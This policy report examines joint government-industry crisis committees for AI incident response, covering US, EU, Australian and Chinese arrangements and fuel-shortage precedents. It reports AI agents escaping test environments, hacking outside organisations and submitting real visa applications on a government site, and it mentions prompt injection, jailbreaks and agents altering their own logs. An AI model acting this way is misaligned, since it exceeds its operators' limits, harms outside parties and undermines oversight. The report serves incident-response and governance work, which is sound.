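# Joint government-industry crisis committees as a model for AI incident response

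## What is a joint crisis committee, and why consider one for AI?

A joint crisis committee is a temporary or standby body in which government officials and company representatives coordinate the response to an emergency. Governments set up such bodies during fuel shortages, port congestion and the COVID-19 pandemic, when private firms owned much of what the public needed. Officials contributed legal powers and public money, while companies contributed stock figures, staff, lorries and factories. AI has a similar division, with a few companies building and running the most capable systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

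The case for copying the arrangement depends on whether officials and companies act sooner together than they probably would have otherwise, and on who gains from their decisions. A committee can act quickly but unfairly, for instance by agreeing overnight on a measure that mostly benefits the firms on it.

### Three forms of committee

Bodies with similar names can have very different powers. An advisory committee gives ministers the industry's information and recommendations, and the ministers then decide what to do, using their departments' ordinary powers. In an AI emergency, the committee's members might explain which other models share a flaw.

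A coordinating committee cannot give orders either. The companies agree in its meetings who will do what, then do it voluntarily. For example, AI companies might agree to block the same group of attackers on the same day. Such agreements between rivals can break antitrust law, so this form of committee may need a competition-law exemption, which is legal permission to coordinate in ways the law otherwise forbids.

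A directing committee runs operations. A statute or an emergency order gives its officials the power to require a shipment, a production run or, in the AI case, the withdrawal of a model from service.

A committee can also change from one form to another even if its written terms stay the same. For example, if ministers under pressure accept every recommendation, the advisers are in effect making the decisions.

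### One working cycle

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a system that acts on its own using software tools. The agent leaves its test environment and exploits a flaw in widely used software to get into several other firms' servers.

The cycle starts with a trigger, an event that meets criteria the members agreed on beforehand. Here it might be any uninstructed entry into an outside system. The company then notifies the committee's duty officer and shares what it knows. Next, the members pool their information, because none of them can see the whole event. The AI company has the agent's logs, the cloud provider has the network traffic, and the firms that were broken into know what is missing. Other AI companies can check whether their own agents have found the same flaw.

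Based on this information, the committee jointly decides what to do, perhaps to warn every user of the software before a repair is ready and to suspend similar tests elsewhere. The firms carry out the decision on their own systems. Afterwards, the members review who knew what and when, and change the trigger or the contact list if either failed.

The cycle can easily stall at the joint decision. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, effective response depends on clear authority to take disruptive action, such as isolating machines or disabling an application. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends two preparations that require few resources: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking in advance which trusted relationships exist with AI companies and allied regulators.

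The historical evidence for preparing early comes largely from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which examined the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concluded that governance in a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but the finding favours setting up a committee before a crisis rather than improvising one. Membership also matters. The White House's AI task force leaves out CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and experts expect this to hamper the task force's work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

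### Why bring the companies in, and what is the risk?

Governments bring companies into crisis committees because the companies hold the data, staff and equipment. Governments depend heavily on companies in AI. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. When a company hosts its own model, only its engineers can readily inspect the logs, restore an earlier version or switch the model off, so even a ministry with the power to order a shutdown needs the company to carry it out. The argument is weaker for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off the downloaded copies. For those models, the useful committee members may be cloud providers and security firms.

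The same dependence creates a risk, because a company whose system caused the damage may sit in the meeting that decides how serious the damage was, whether to tell the public and whether its competitors must also stop work. The company may also learn early what rules the government is considering, and help write them.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads its regulators to serve the industry at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery, because officials who rely on companies for facts and work beside company managers for weeks can come to see the problem as the companies do.

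### What counts as an AI incident?

An AI incident occurs when an AI system causes harm, or someone attacks or misuses it, seriously enough to need a response. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, proposed two working categories, attacks on AI systems and harm caused by their use or malfunction.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a further kind of event called a control incident. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI in general.) In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Those limits may define the task or protect human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. The event may happen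 in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if no outsider is harmed.

The same outcome can belong to any of these kinds. For example, an agent might copy customer records from a company's server and send them to an outside address.

- If a criminal planted hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read, a technique called prompt injection, the event is an attack on the AI system. The agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed in such a case, because an adversary directed them.
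- If a paying user of the AI service told the agent to steal the records, the event is misuse. The October definitions cover attacks and control incidents, and the closest federal wording for misuse is Raunak and Cihon's. Their examples include a state that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run hacking operations.
- If nobody told the agent to take the records and its operator's rules forbade it, the event is a control incident.

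The categories can overlap. In a cybersecurity incident, according to NIST, NSA and CISA, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another firm's server without being told to therefore causes both. Other control incidents don't involve hacking, such as an agent making unauthorized payments or moving physical machinery.

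A committee needs to decide early which category an incident falls into, because that determines who should take part and how far to trust them. After an attack, the AI company is a victim and has every reason to help. After misuse, it holds the account records that police and other AI providers need. After a control incident, the company is the source of the harm, holds the evidence and is probably the lead investigator, so its conflict of interest is greatest. Even specialists have not settled how to divide duties. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

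The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent finding a way out of its test environment but happening not to use it would qualify.

It is hard to design triggers that catch near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test with eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, a lighter alert or neither, and applies it to ten cases. Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Those three included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though the test was designed to catch near misses. Because the authors applied their own criteria to only ten cases, the exercise is better for finding faults in the test than for measuring its reliability.

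According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the files that contain the trained system, must be reported only if it causes a death, an injury or property damage. A crisis committee that waited for evidence of harm would miss its best chance to act. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating a few kinds of event immediately, including theft of weights and a developer's loss of control over its model. They cite as precedent the international health rule that requires countries to report any case of smallpox.

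They also found that judging incidents one at a time hides large harms. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might have been rated moderate, while the total harm was severe. Grouping linked incidents solves part of this problem, but it does not help much with harms that have no clear beginning or end, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Those suit a permanent regulator that watches for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, because an emergency committee would not know when to convene or disband.

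### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, distinguishes between them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Its members then included Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

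Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among companies and governments. For example, a company might tell its rivals about a new way of defeating safeguards before anyone has used it to cause harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a defined kind of event has occurred, often under a legal duty and a deadline. The information usually flows one way. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it.

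A joint crisis committee is mainly a tool for response, but it depends on information sharing and incident reporting. Its members get to know each other through earlier sharing, and without reporting they may not learn that they need to meet. Reporting alone does not bring help. Under a planned US rule, critical infrastructure operators would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Neither deadline would oblige anyone to decide or repair anything. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, and the rule still awaited White House review on 10 November 2026, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

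The Frontier Model Forum argues for defining reportable incidents narrowly, because many minor reports would obscure the important ones, and for handling most near misses through voluntary channels. It adds that companies will share less if what they say in a voluntary forum can trigger a legal duty. That concern is reasonable, but the Forum's members would have to comply with a broader rule, which is a reason for caution about its conclusion. Gomez and colleagues' results instead support requiring companies to report some events before any harm appears. Two thresholds would partly address both concerns, with a low one for notifying the authority and a higher one for convening the committee.

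### Measuring whether a committee is fast

Dividing a committee's response into intervals helps clarify what "responded quickly" means. Public health already does this with the 7-1-7 target, which calls for detecting an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notifying health authorities within one day of detection, and completing the early response within seven days of notification.

Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, applied the 7-1-7 targets to 1,435 health events in Thailand. Detection was on time in 85% of events, notification in 73% and response in 83%, but only 50% of events met all three targets. The step most often late varied by type of event. For the most dangerous diseases, notification was on time in 95% of events and response in 99%, but detection in only 71%.

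In other countries, delays occurred at different stages. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covered 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and response was the stage least often completed on time, at 49%. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of 134 events in Liberia, recorded obstacles to response in 82% of events and to notification in only 15%. A single figure for total speed would have hidden these differences.

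The health target has no separate interval for deciding. For a joint committee, that interval matters most, because the committee's contribution is that government and industry decide together. The measure therefore needs four intervals, including one for deciding.

| Interval | Begins when | Ends when | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | the harmful event starts | a person or monitoring system flags it | better monitoring, outside complaints |
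| Detection to notification | someone flags the event | the responsible authority learns of it | deadlines, legal protection for those who report |
| Notification to joint decision | the authority learns of it | officials and firms settle on a measure | a named lead, pooled data, authority agreed in advance |
| Decision to effect | they settle on the measure | the harm stops or measurably falls | staff, equipment, software repairs |

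Detection needs to be defined carefully for AI incidents. Thai health officials count an event as detected when it first enters any record. An AI company's computers may log an agent's every action automatically, so by that rule detection would be instant, even if nobody read the log for a month.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a break-in goes unnoticed for 20 days, the company takes 3 days to report it, the authorities take 4 days to decide what to do, and the repair takes 3 days to work, for a total of 30 days. A committee that cuts the decision to one day saves three days, while monitoring that halves the detection time saves ten. Three days can still matter a lot if the damage grows quickly. If the number of compromised machines doubles every day, stopping the attack three days earlier leaves an eighth as many. A committee can also cause delays, so a company that could switch off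 an AI agent in a minute should not wait for a meeting to do it.

Each interval then needs to be compared with what would probably have happened without the committee. Companies would usually still have repaired their systems, and ministries would usually still have used their ordinary powers and called the people they knew.

Comparing conditions before and after a committee's creation is a misleading way to measure its effect, mainly because governments create committees when things are at their worst. Many emergencies then ease anyway, as prices adjust, demand falls or repairs already under way take effect. Suppose attackers exploit a software flaw 400 times a day when a committee convenes and 100 times a day a week later. The committee appears to have prevented 300 attacks a day. But if attacks through a similar flaw fell from 400 to 130 a day over the same length of time without a committee,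 a better estimate is 30.

A new committee often collects better data, so recorded incidents may rise while the real number falls. Comparisons between groups can also mislead. In the Thai figures, notifications of the most dangerous diseases, which the law requires within three hours, were on time far more often than average. The law may explain some of the difference, but doctors would presumably hurry to report plague or Ebola without a deadline.

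The better evidence comes from similar emergencies that had no committee, or from forecasts made before the committee existed. Where neither is available, the measures that firms and departments began before the first meeting give a rough idea of what would have happened without the committee.

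## What joint bodies for AI incidents exist now?

As of December 2026, the closest thing to a joint crisis committee for AI is a US group in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals and energy networks, share information about software flaws. It covers only some kinds of AI incidents. In most other arrangements, companies advise officials or report to them but are not members. One other arrangement is a pledge that six companies signed.

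| Arrangement | Who takes part | Basis | What it can do | Companies' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US coordination group, July 2026 | AI developers, essential-service providers, federal agencies | Executive order | Share information on software flaws, coordinate responses | Members |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six AI companies and the president | Voluntary pledge | Set standards at regular meetings | Signatories |
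| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Four federal officials | Presidential announcement and charter | Recommend policy, collect incident reports | Advisers and reporters |
| Federal incident practices, October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary guidance | Receive reports of control incidents and near misses | Voluntary reporters |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | EU law | Receive reports, demand information, impose fines | Compulsory reporters |
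| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State law | Receive reports | Compulsory reporters |
| China's emergency plan and guidelines | State authorities | National plan | Grade incidents, run a four-phase response | Unclear |
| Australia's crisis framework | Officials and infrastructure operators | Existing government framework | Convene the people needed in an emergency | Invited participants |
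| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Summit diplomacy | Exchange word of incidents | None announced |

The American arrangements are based on the president's authority over federal agencies and on the companies' consent. This made them quick to set up, and it lets each company largely decide how much to cooperate.

### The July coordination group

A June 2026 executive order told the Treasury, the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the office of the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, to create an AI and cybersecurity coordination group. The White House announced it in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Its members tell each other about the vulnerabilities they find in their software so they can coordinate repairs and avoid doing the same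 work twice.

Much of the urgency came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had released in April to selected organisations only, because it could find critical software flaws. Anthropic later widened access from about 50 organisations to nearly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing*. Officials worried that attackers would use such models against banks, hospitals and energy networks.

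Suppose two companies' models independently find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use to store patient records. Without the group, each company would probably contact the program's maker on its own, and the hospitals might hear nothing until a repair came out. The group could get one warning to the hospitals' representatives on the first day, so that hospitals could disconnect the program or watch it more closely until it was repaired. The group would therefore probably speed up notification, though it would not speed up the repair.

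Members also learn about unrepaired flaws before outsiders do, so it matters who the members are. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that they included developers of open-source models but did not name them. Nvidia, Meta and the startup Reflection all offer such models in the US. Until the government publishes a list of members, outsiders cannot check whether smaller hospitals or newer AI companies have access.

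The group's subject is also narrow. It covers flaws in widely used software, and would cover an agent that escaped by exploiting one. The group would have no obvious reason to meet about an agent that filed false documents through an ordinary public website, because that agent would not be exploiting a flaw.

The June order described by SOFX, apparently the same one, also covered government testing of models before release. Trump had held back an earlier version in May because he was concerned that a 90-day review would put US companies behind Chinese competitors, and the final order allowed 30 days. So the industry's competitive position had influenced the government's terms before the group first met. Some relations between the companies and their new partners were also strained. The Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from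 using its technology, and the two were still in court.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it asks companies that train and deploy the most capable models to set up four layers of control:

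1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
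3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that repairs happen.

None of the layers includes a government official. If an agent breaks out of a test, the incident is reported to the company's own directors, and a federal agency learns of it only if the company chooses to disclose it or some other rule requires disclosure. This arrangement helps guard against carelessness inside a company but does very little to speed up a response that involves several companies.

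The joint part of the accord is a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no legal requirement, and Trump called it morally binding. It has no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to sign. Their absence from the accord is a loss for incident response because both run large cloud services and may hold the network records that show where an escaped agent went.

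Some officials think the accord is stronger than it looks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, and others believe outside audits and direct reports to a board have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. Presumably they mean that directors who ignore an auditor's written warning expose themselves and the company to lawsuits. That may well make boards more careful, but securities law exists to protect investors, and an incident can do a lot of harm to people with no stake in the company without moving its share price.

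### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three members are Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection regulator; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their task includes contact with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

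All four members of the Force are officials, so it is not a joint committee in the sense used here. Companies advise it and report to it. According to Curi, Kupor planned to begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and expected the Force to stay in close touch with AI companies.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day window for its work, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The window should therefore close around 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and what the Force calls model control and accountability.

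The Force then divided up the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the September accord, where the signatories will probably have their most regular contact with officials. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The leaders also warned the companies that week that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. The White House said the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

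The warning's legal basis is uncertain because the Force has no statutory authority or budget. Its leaders have powers in their other jobs, though, and Ferguson is using his. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR over agents that escaped from test environments, as Stan reported.

This arrangement is awkward for a body that wants candid early warnings. An engineer who calls Michael's channel on the first night of an incident may be giving evidence to a colleague of someone investigating the company, and the company's lawyers will know it. Some legal protection for reporters might help. But the investigation is one of the few visible signs that closeness to the companies has not made the government lenient. A committee with no ties to investigators would probably learn more from the companies but be less likely to act on it.

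The members also disagree about how much the government should do. Curi describes one camp, including Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that has encouraged some oversight, such as the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have put top models through those reviews. Michael, who is designing the reporting system, belongs to a second camp, which worries that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. His wariness of regulation might lead to a light system that companies use, or to one that requires too little of them.

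Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the task force will assess the technology's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Kupor has suggested that several federal agencies may end up dividing AI regulation among themselves.

The work was still under way at the start of December. Neither the science advisers' report nor a design for Michael's reporting system appears to have come out. In the opinion article *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, reposted on 3 December, Wasinger and Yang (2026) treat the 120-day review as unfinished and add that its remit reportedly includes how companies report AI incidents and how Washington should respond. If so, the United States has a body studying incident response, but for now the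 country has to improvise when an incident occurs.

### The missing cybersecurity agency

The sharpest criticism of the Force concerns CISA, the agency that works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The day after Trump's announcement, Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the Force. Four weeks later, Geller found that CISA was still absent from public discussion of the Force.

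CISA had already run an exercise on AI incidents, which brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, SecurityWeek reported. The participants looked for ways to share information, tested their response procedures and noted what needed improvement. A standby committee needs this kind of preparation, but the people who did it are not on the Force.

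Still, the exercise dealt with incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. This is the standard definition of a cybersecurity problem, and it fits attacks on AI systems better than it fits control incidents, so CISA's experience would have helped the Force more with attacks.

The best available answer to the criticism is that CISA has kept a role elsewhere. On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, it published practices for AI incidents jointly with NIST and the NSA, and under those practices it is one of the agencies that receive reports. CISA therefore gets information but does not take part when the four officials discuss what to do. Companies may also have two federal places to report the same event, CISA and its partners or Michael's planned system, which would add a small but avoidable delay in the first hours of an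 incident.

### The October practices, step by step

The practices are voluntary and concern incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. Anthropic's October disclosure of one such incident, recounted in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), shows what the practices call for. Anthropic had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

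Hoefer lists what the agencies want from a developer in such a case. The steps below are in roughly the order the work would happen.

1. **Keep tamper-resistant logs.** This has to happen before anything goes wrong. An agent that can write to its own log could change or delete the record of its actions, deliberately or by accident, so the log needs to sit somewhere the agent cannot edit. For the visa applications, it would hold each page the model opened and each form it sent.
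2. **Preserve the evidence.** Developers often wipe and rebuild test environments between runs. After an incident they need to stop doing that and save the model version, its instructions and the state of the machines.
3. **Reconstruct what the agents did.** Investigators turn the saved records into a timeline. Here it would start with the failed practice page and end with the last application, and it should also show whether any other test runs reached the live site.
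4. **Find the root cause.** The broken practice page set off the visa incident, but it's a poor candidate for the root cause. The model also had access to the open internet, and apparently nothing stopped it from submitting forms there. A company that only repaired the page would be waiting for the next page to break.
5. **Write an after-action report.** This records what happened, how well the response worked and what the company will change. Other developers can learn from it if they get to see it.
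6. **Strengthen the controls before restarting.** The system should not resume until the developer has dealt with what allowed the incident. In the visa case that might mean blocking live government sites from the test environment and checking that the block works.

The practices also set up channels for developers to report control incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Hoefer argues that these reports would gradually show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm. This is a strong argument for including near misses, because control incidents alone may be too few and too varied to show a pattern. But a candid report records what engineers knew and when, which makes it just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

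Most of these steps organise one company's response to its own incident. They should improve later stages such as learning and repair, and good logs would make detection possible. They do less to settle what several companies and agencies should do together on the day of an incident. Under voluntary guidance, for example, the developer decides whether its own controls are now strong enough to resume testing, while every day of suspension costs it money. An outside auditor of the kind the September accord requires could check that decision, as could a committee with the power to keep the system switched off.

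### How other governments arrange it

The European Union and California have imposed legal duties on companies rather than create joint bodies. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under an accompanying voluntary code of practice, a first report is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days of a death.

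California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. This is a sensible choice, since the agency already has duty officers and knows how to mobilise others. But the law does not give companies a role in any response that follows.

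In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force demands that companies disclose incidents immediately, but no law backs the demand. California's law carries civil penalties and usually gives companies 15 days to report. A company in a hurry to protect its reputation may well tell the Force first, while one that wants to say as little as possible will follow California's law, which also requires reporting in fewer circumstances.

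Australia comes nearer to a standby committee. Its National Coordination Mechanism can quickly bring infrastructure operators and officials together in a crisis. The National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the country to handling AI incidents within this existing crisis framework, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). The framework assigns each hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a plan. AI is not listed as a separate hazard, so an AI incident would probably go to the cybersecurity minister, with the Department of Home Affairs coordinating under the cyber response plan.

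The Strategist argues that this would often involve the wrong people. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, nobody has broken into a computer, so the cyber plan would be of little use. The frontier developers, data centre operators and AI safety institutes that could help are mostly unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system, and the law on critical infrastructure does not treat advanced AI computing as a separate source of risk.

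The article recommends that the Australian government adopt a dedicated AI crisis plan within the same framework. The plan would set out beforehand who may restrict access to a model, roll back a service or ask a computing provider to act, and what would happen to essential services that depend on the model or service. It would also include practical contacts abroad, especially in the United States, since many of the models and companies involved would be foreign. Australia would practise the plan in its regular national exercises. The article's diagnosis does not depend on this proposal, because a mechanism for convening people quickly is of limited use if it convenes the wrong people.

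China had gone further on paper by early 2025. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a potential national disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. National guidelines add severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. The Strategist called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, as of February 2026. Severity levels set in advance how serious an event must be before higher authorities step in, which an improvised committee would have to decide during the incident. The plan is still weak evidence of how fast officials can respond, which only exercises or real incidents would show.

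The United States and China also have a channel for AI incidents, announced after a summit in September 2026. It connects the two governments, and companies have no announced role in it. Each government can pass on only what it knows, so it can report an incident inside a private laboratory only after the laboratory has told it. If an American company takes two months to notice that its agent has entered a Chinese server, any warning through the channel will be at least two months late.

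## Did joint committees speed the response to fuel shortages?

In fuel emergencies, joint committees have helped oil companies get permission to cooperate within days, but there is much less evidence that this got fuel to empty service stations any sooner. Australia's 2026 shortage is the most useful case because the government, the competition regulator and the industry all left dated records. Australia's arrangements are tied to an international system that oil-importing countries built in the 1970s.

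### The system built after the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and some other countries that supported Israel. Importing countries then bid against each other for the remaining cargoes. In 1974 a group of them founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks and to share oil in a severe shortage.

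Governments needed the oil companies' help with fuel shortages because the companies ran the tankers and terminals and knew where each cargo was. The IEA therefore has an Industry Advisory Board of oil company representatives, which advises officials on emergency planning. But sharing oil would require the companies to do more than advise. To redirect a tanker from a well-stocked country to one where refineries are running dry, for example, they would have to tell each other about cargoes and customers and agree on who gives up what. Between competitors, that looks a lot like dividing up a market, which American antitrust law forbids.

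Section 252 of the US Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 deals with this problem. It lets oil companies join a voluntary agreement to carry out the IEA's emergency programme, and gives them a legal defence if someone later brings an antitrust case over what they did under the agreement. In return, they accept several safeguards:

- A full-time federal employee must call and chair the meetings. The law exempts meetings of the IEA's own bodies, however, so this rule does not bind the Industry Advisory Board.
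- Participants must keep a full record of their meetings, with a verbatim transcript where practicable, and a record of what they tell each other between meetings. The antitrust authorities can read both.
- The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission take part in drafting the agreement and monitor how the companies carry it out. The agreement needs the Attorney General's approval.

If AI companies coordinated through an international body under a similar exemption from the chairing rule, they could meet without an official chairing.

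The IEA tests its system with hypothetical disruptions. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, one exercise runs entirely by email and checks whether member countries can communicate and collect emergency data. Another brings delegates to Paris to practise carrying out a response plan.

IEA members released oil stocks during emergencies in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and again in March 2026, according to NACS's *IEA to Release 'Largest Ever' Oil Stock Reserve*. The plan for companies to redirect each other's cargoes has apparently never been used outside exercises. So section 252 is an example of how to write safeguards for rivals who cooperate, but there is almost no evidence about how fast they would act.

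A stock release depends mainly on governments, which order it and hold most of the oil. Member countries' emergency stockpiles contain over 1.2 billion barrels, while companies hold 600 million under government obligation. By mid-May 2026 countries had released some 250 million barrels, according to the 14 May *Fuel Security Update* (2026) from HVIA, Australia's heavy vehicle industry association. This replaced about a quarter of the oil lost since the start of the war in Iran, a shortfall of about a billion barrels. Little of the speed of the release can be credited to the Industry Advisory Board, since governments could have opened their own stocks without it.

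### Australia's slow start and fast permission

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran escalated on 28 February 2026, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. Australia imports about four-fifths of its petrol, diesel and jet fuel. Tankers kept arriving, but drivers and farmers rushed to fill up, and some service stations ran out of fuel.

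On 11 March the Australian Institute of Petroleum said that its members, Ampol, BP, Mobil and Viva Energy, were supplying their regular customers first and had stopped spot sales, which are one-off sales to buyers without a contract. This was lawful, but it left out those buyers, including many in rural areas. The government said that day that there was no national shortage, only local disruption from spikes in demand, according to the Australian Treasury's *Fair go for consumers at the bowser* (2026) (a bowser is a petrol pump). It promised to help the industry get permission to coordinate supply, and it convened the National Oil Supplies Emergency Committee.

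The Australian Institute of Petroleum's *National Oil Supplies Emergency Committee (NOSEC)* (2017) describes Australia's standing joint body for fuel emergencies. A federal official chairs the committee, and its members come from the states and the oil industry. It makes sure ministers have information and advice about supply, manages the national plan for a fuel emergency, and serves as the national emergency organisation that the IEA requires of each member country. Its member companies favour leaving as much as possible to the market and existing commercial practices.

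The committee therefore gives advice, and membership does not protect rivals who divide up deliveries. For example, if Ampol had spare diesel at a port where Mobil's tanks were empty, the two companies might break competition law by agreeing that Ampol would supply Mobil's customers in nearby towns for a fortnight. Such an agreement needed an authorisation from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which can permit otherwise illegal coordination when the public benefit outweighs the harm.

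The ACCC had said in advance that it was ready to receive an application, according to FX News Group's *Australian competition watchdog to increase fuel market scrutiny*. The institute applied late on Wednesday 18 March, and the ACCC granted an interim authorisation on Friday 20 March.

Permission came 20 days after the escalation. The government took the first 11 days to announce that it would help the industry apply, and the application took another 7. The regulator then decided quickly, in 2 days.

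The delay is surprising because the institute had done this before. On 2 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it applied for permission to coordinate the supply and storage of fuel. It received interim permission the next day and a final decision on 10 September, more than five months later, according to the ACCC (2020). Interim permission therefore saves months, but somebody still has to write the application. A standing permission with its conditions already agreed, which a minister could activate, might have saved most of the week between 11 and 18 March. Parliament passed a fast-track law in May, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *ACCC gains fast track exemption and authorisation powers in exceptional circumstances* (2026).

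AI companies would face the same problem if they had to negotiate legal protection while an agent was running uncontrolled on other firms' servers, and the damage might grow faster.

### The conditions, and an investigation

The interim authorisation let the companies discuss and share information about supply and coordinate deliveries across the country, but not discuss or agree on prices. They also had to follow any direction or advice from the federal, state and territory governments on supplying independent distributors and wholesalers, the smaller firms that serve many farms and country towns.

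Companies can normally ignore government advice, but under this last condition a company that did so risked losing its legal protection. Officials therefore gained the power to direct supplies to independents without emergency legislation. The regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, warned that letting the major companies coordinate "raises real risk of harm to competition".

On 19 March, after receiving the application, the regulator announced a preliminary investigation of the same four companies, according to Newell's *Petrol prices*. It had received reports about diesel supply to independent wholesalers and distributors in regional areas. The regulator does not usually announce investigations, but Cass-Gottlieb said it announced this one because of the issue's significance. The Australian Institute of Petroleum (2026) called the investigation "an unwelcome distraction" and said that its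 members would comply.

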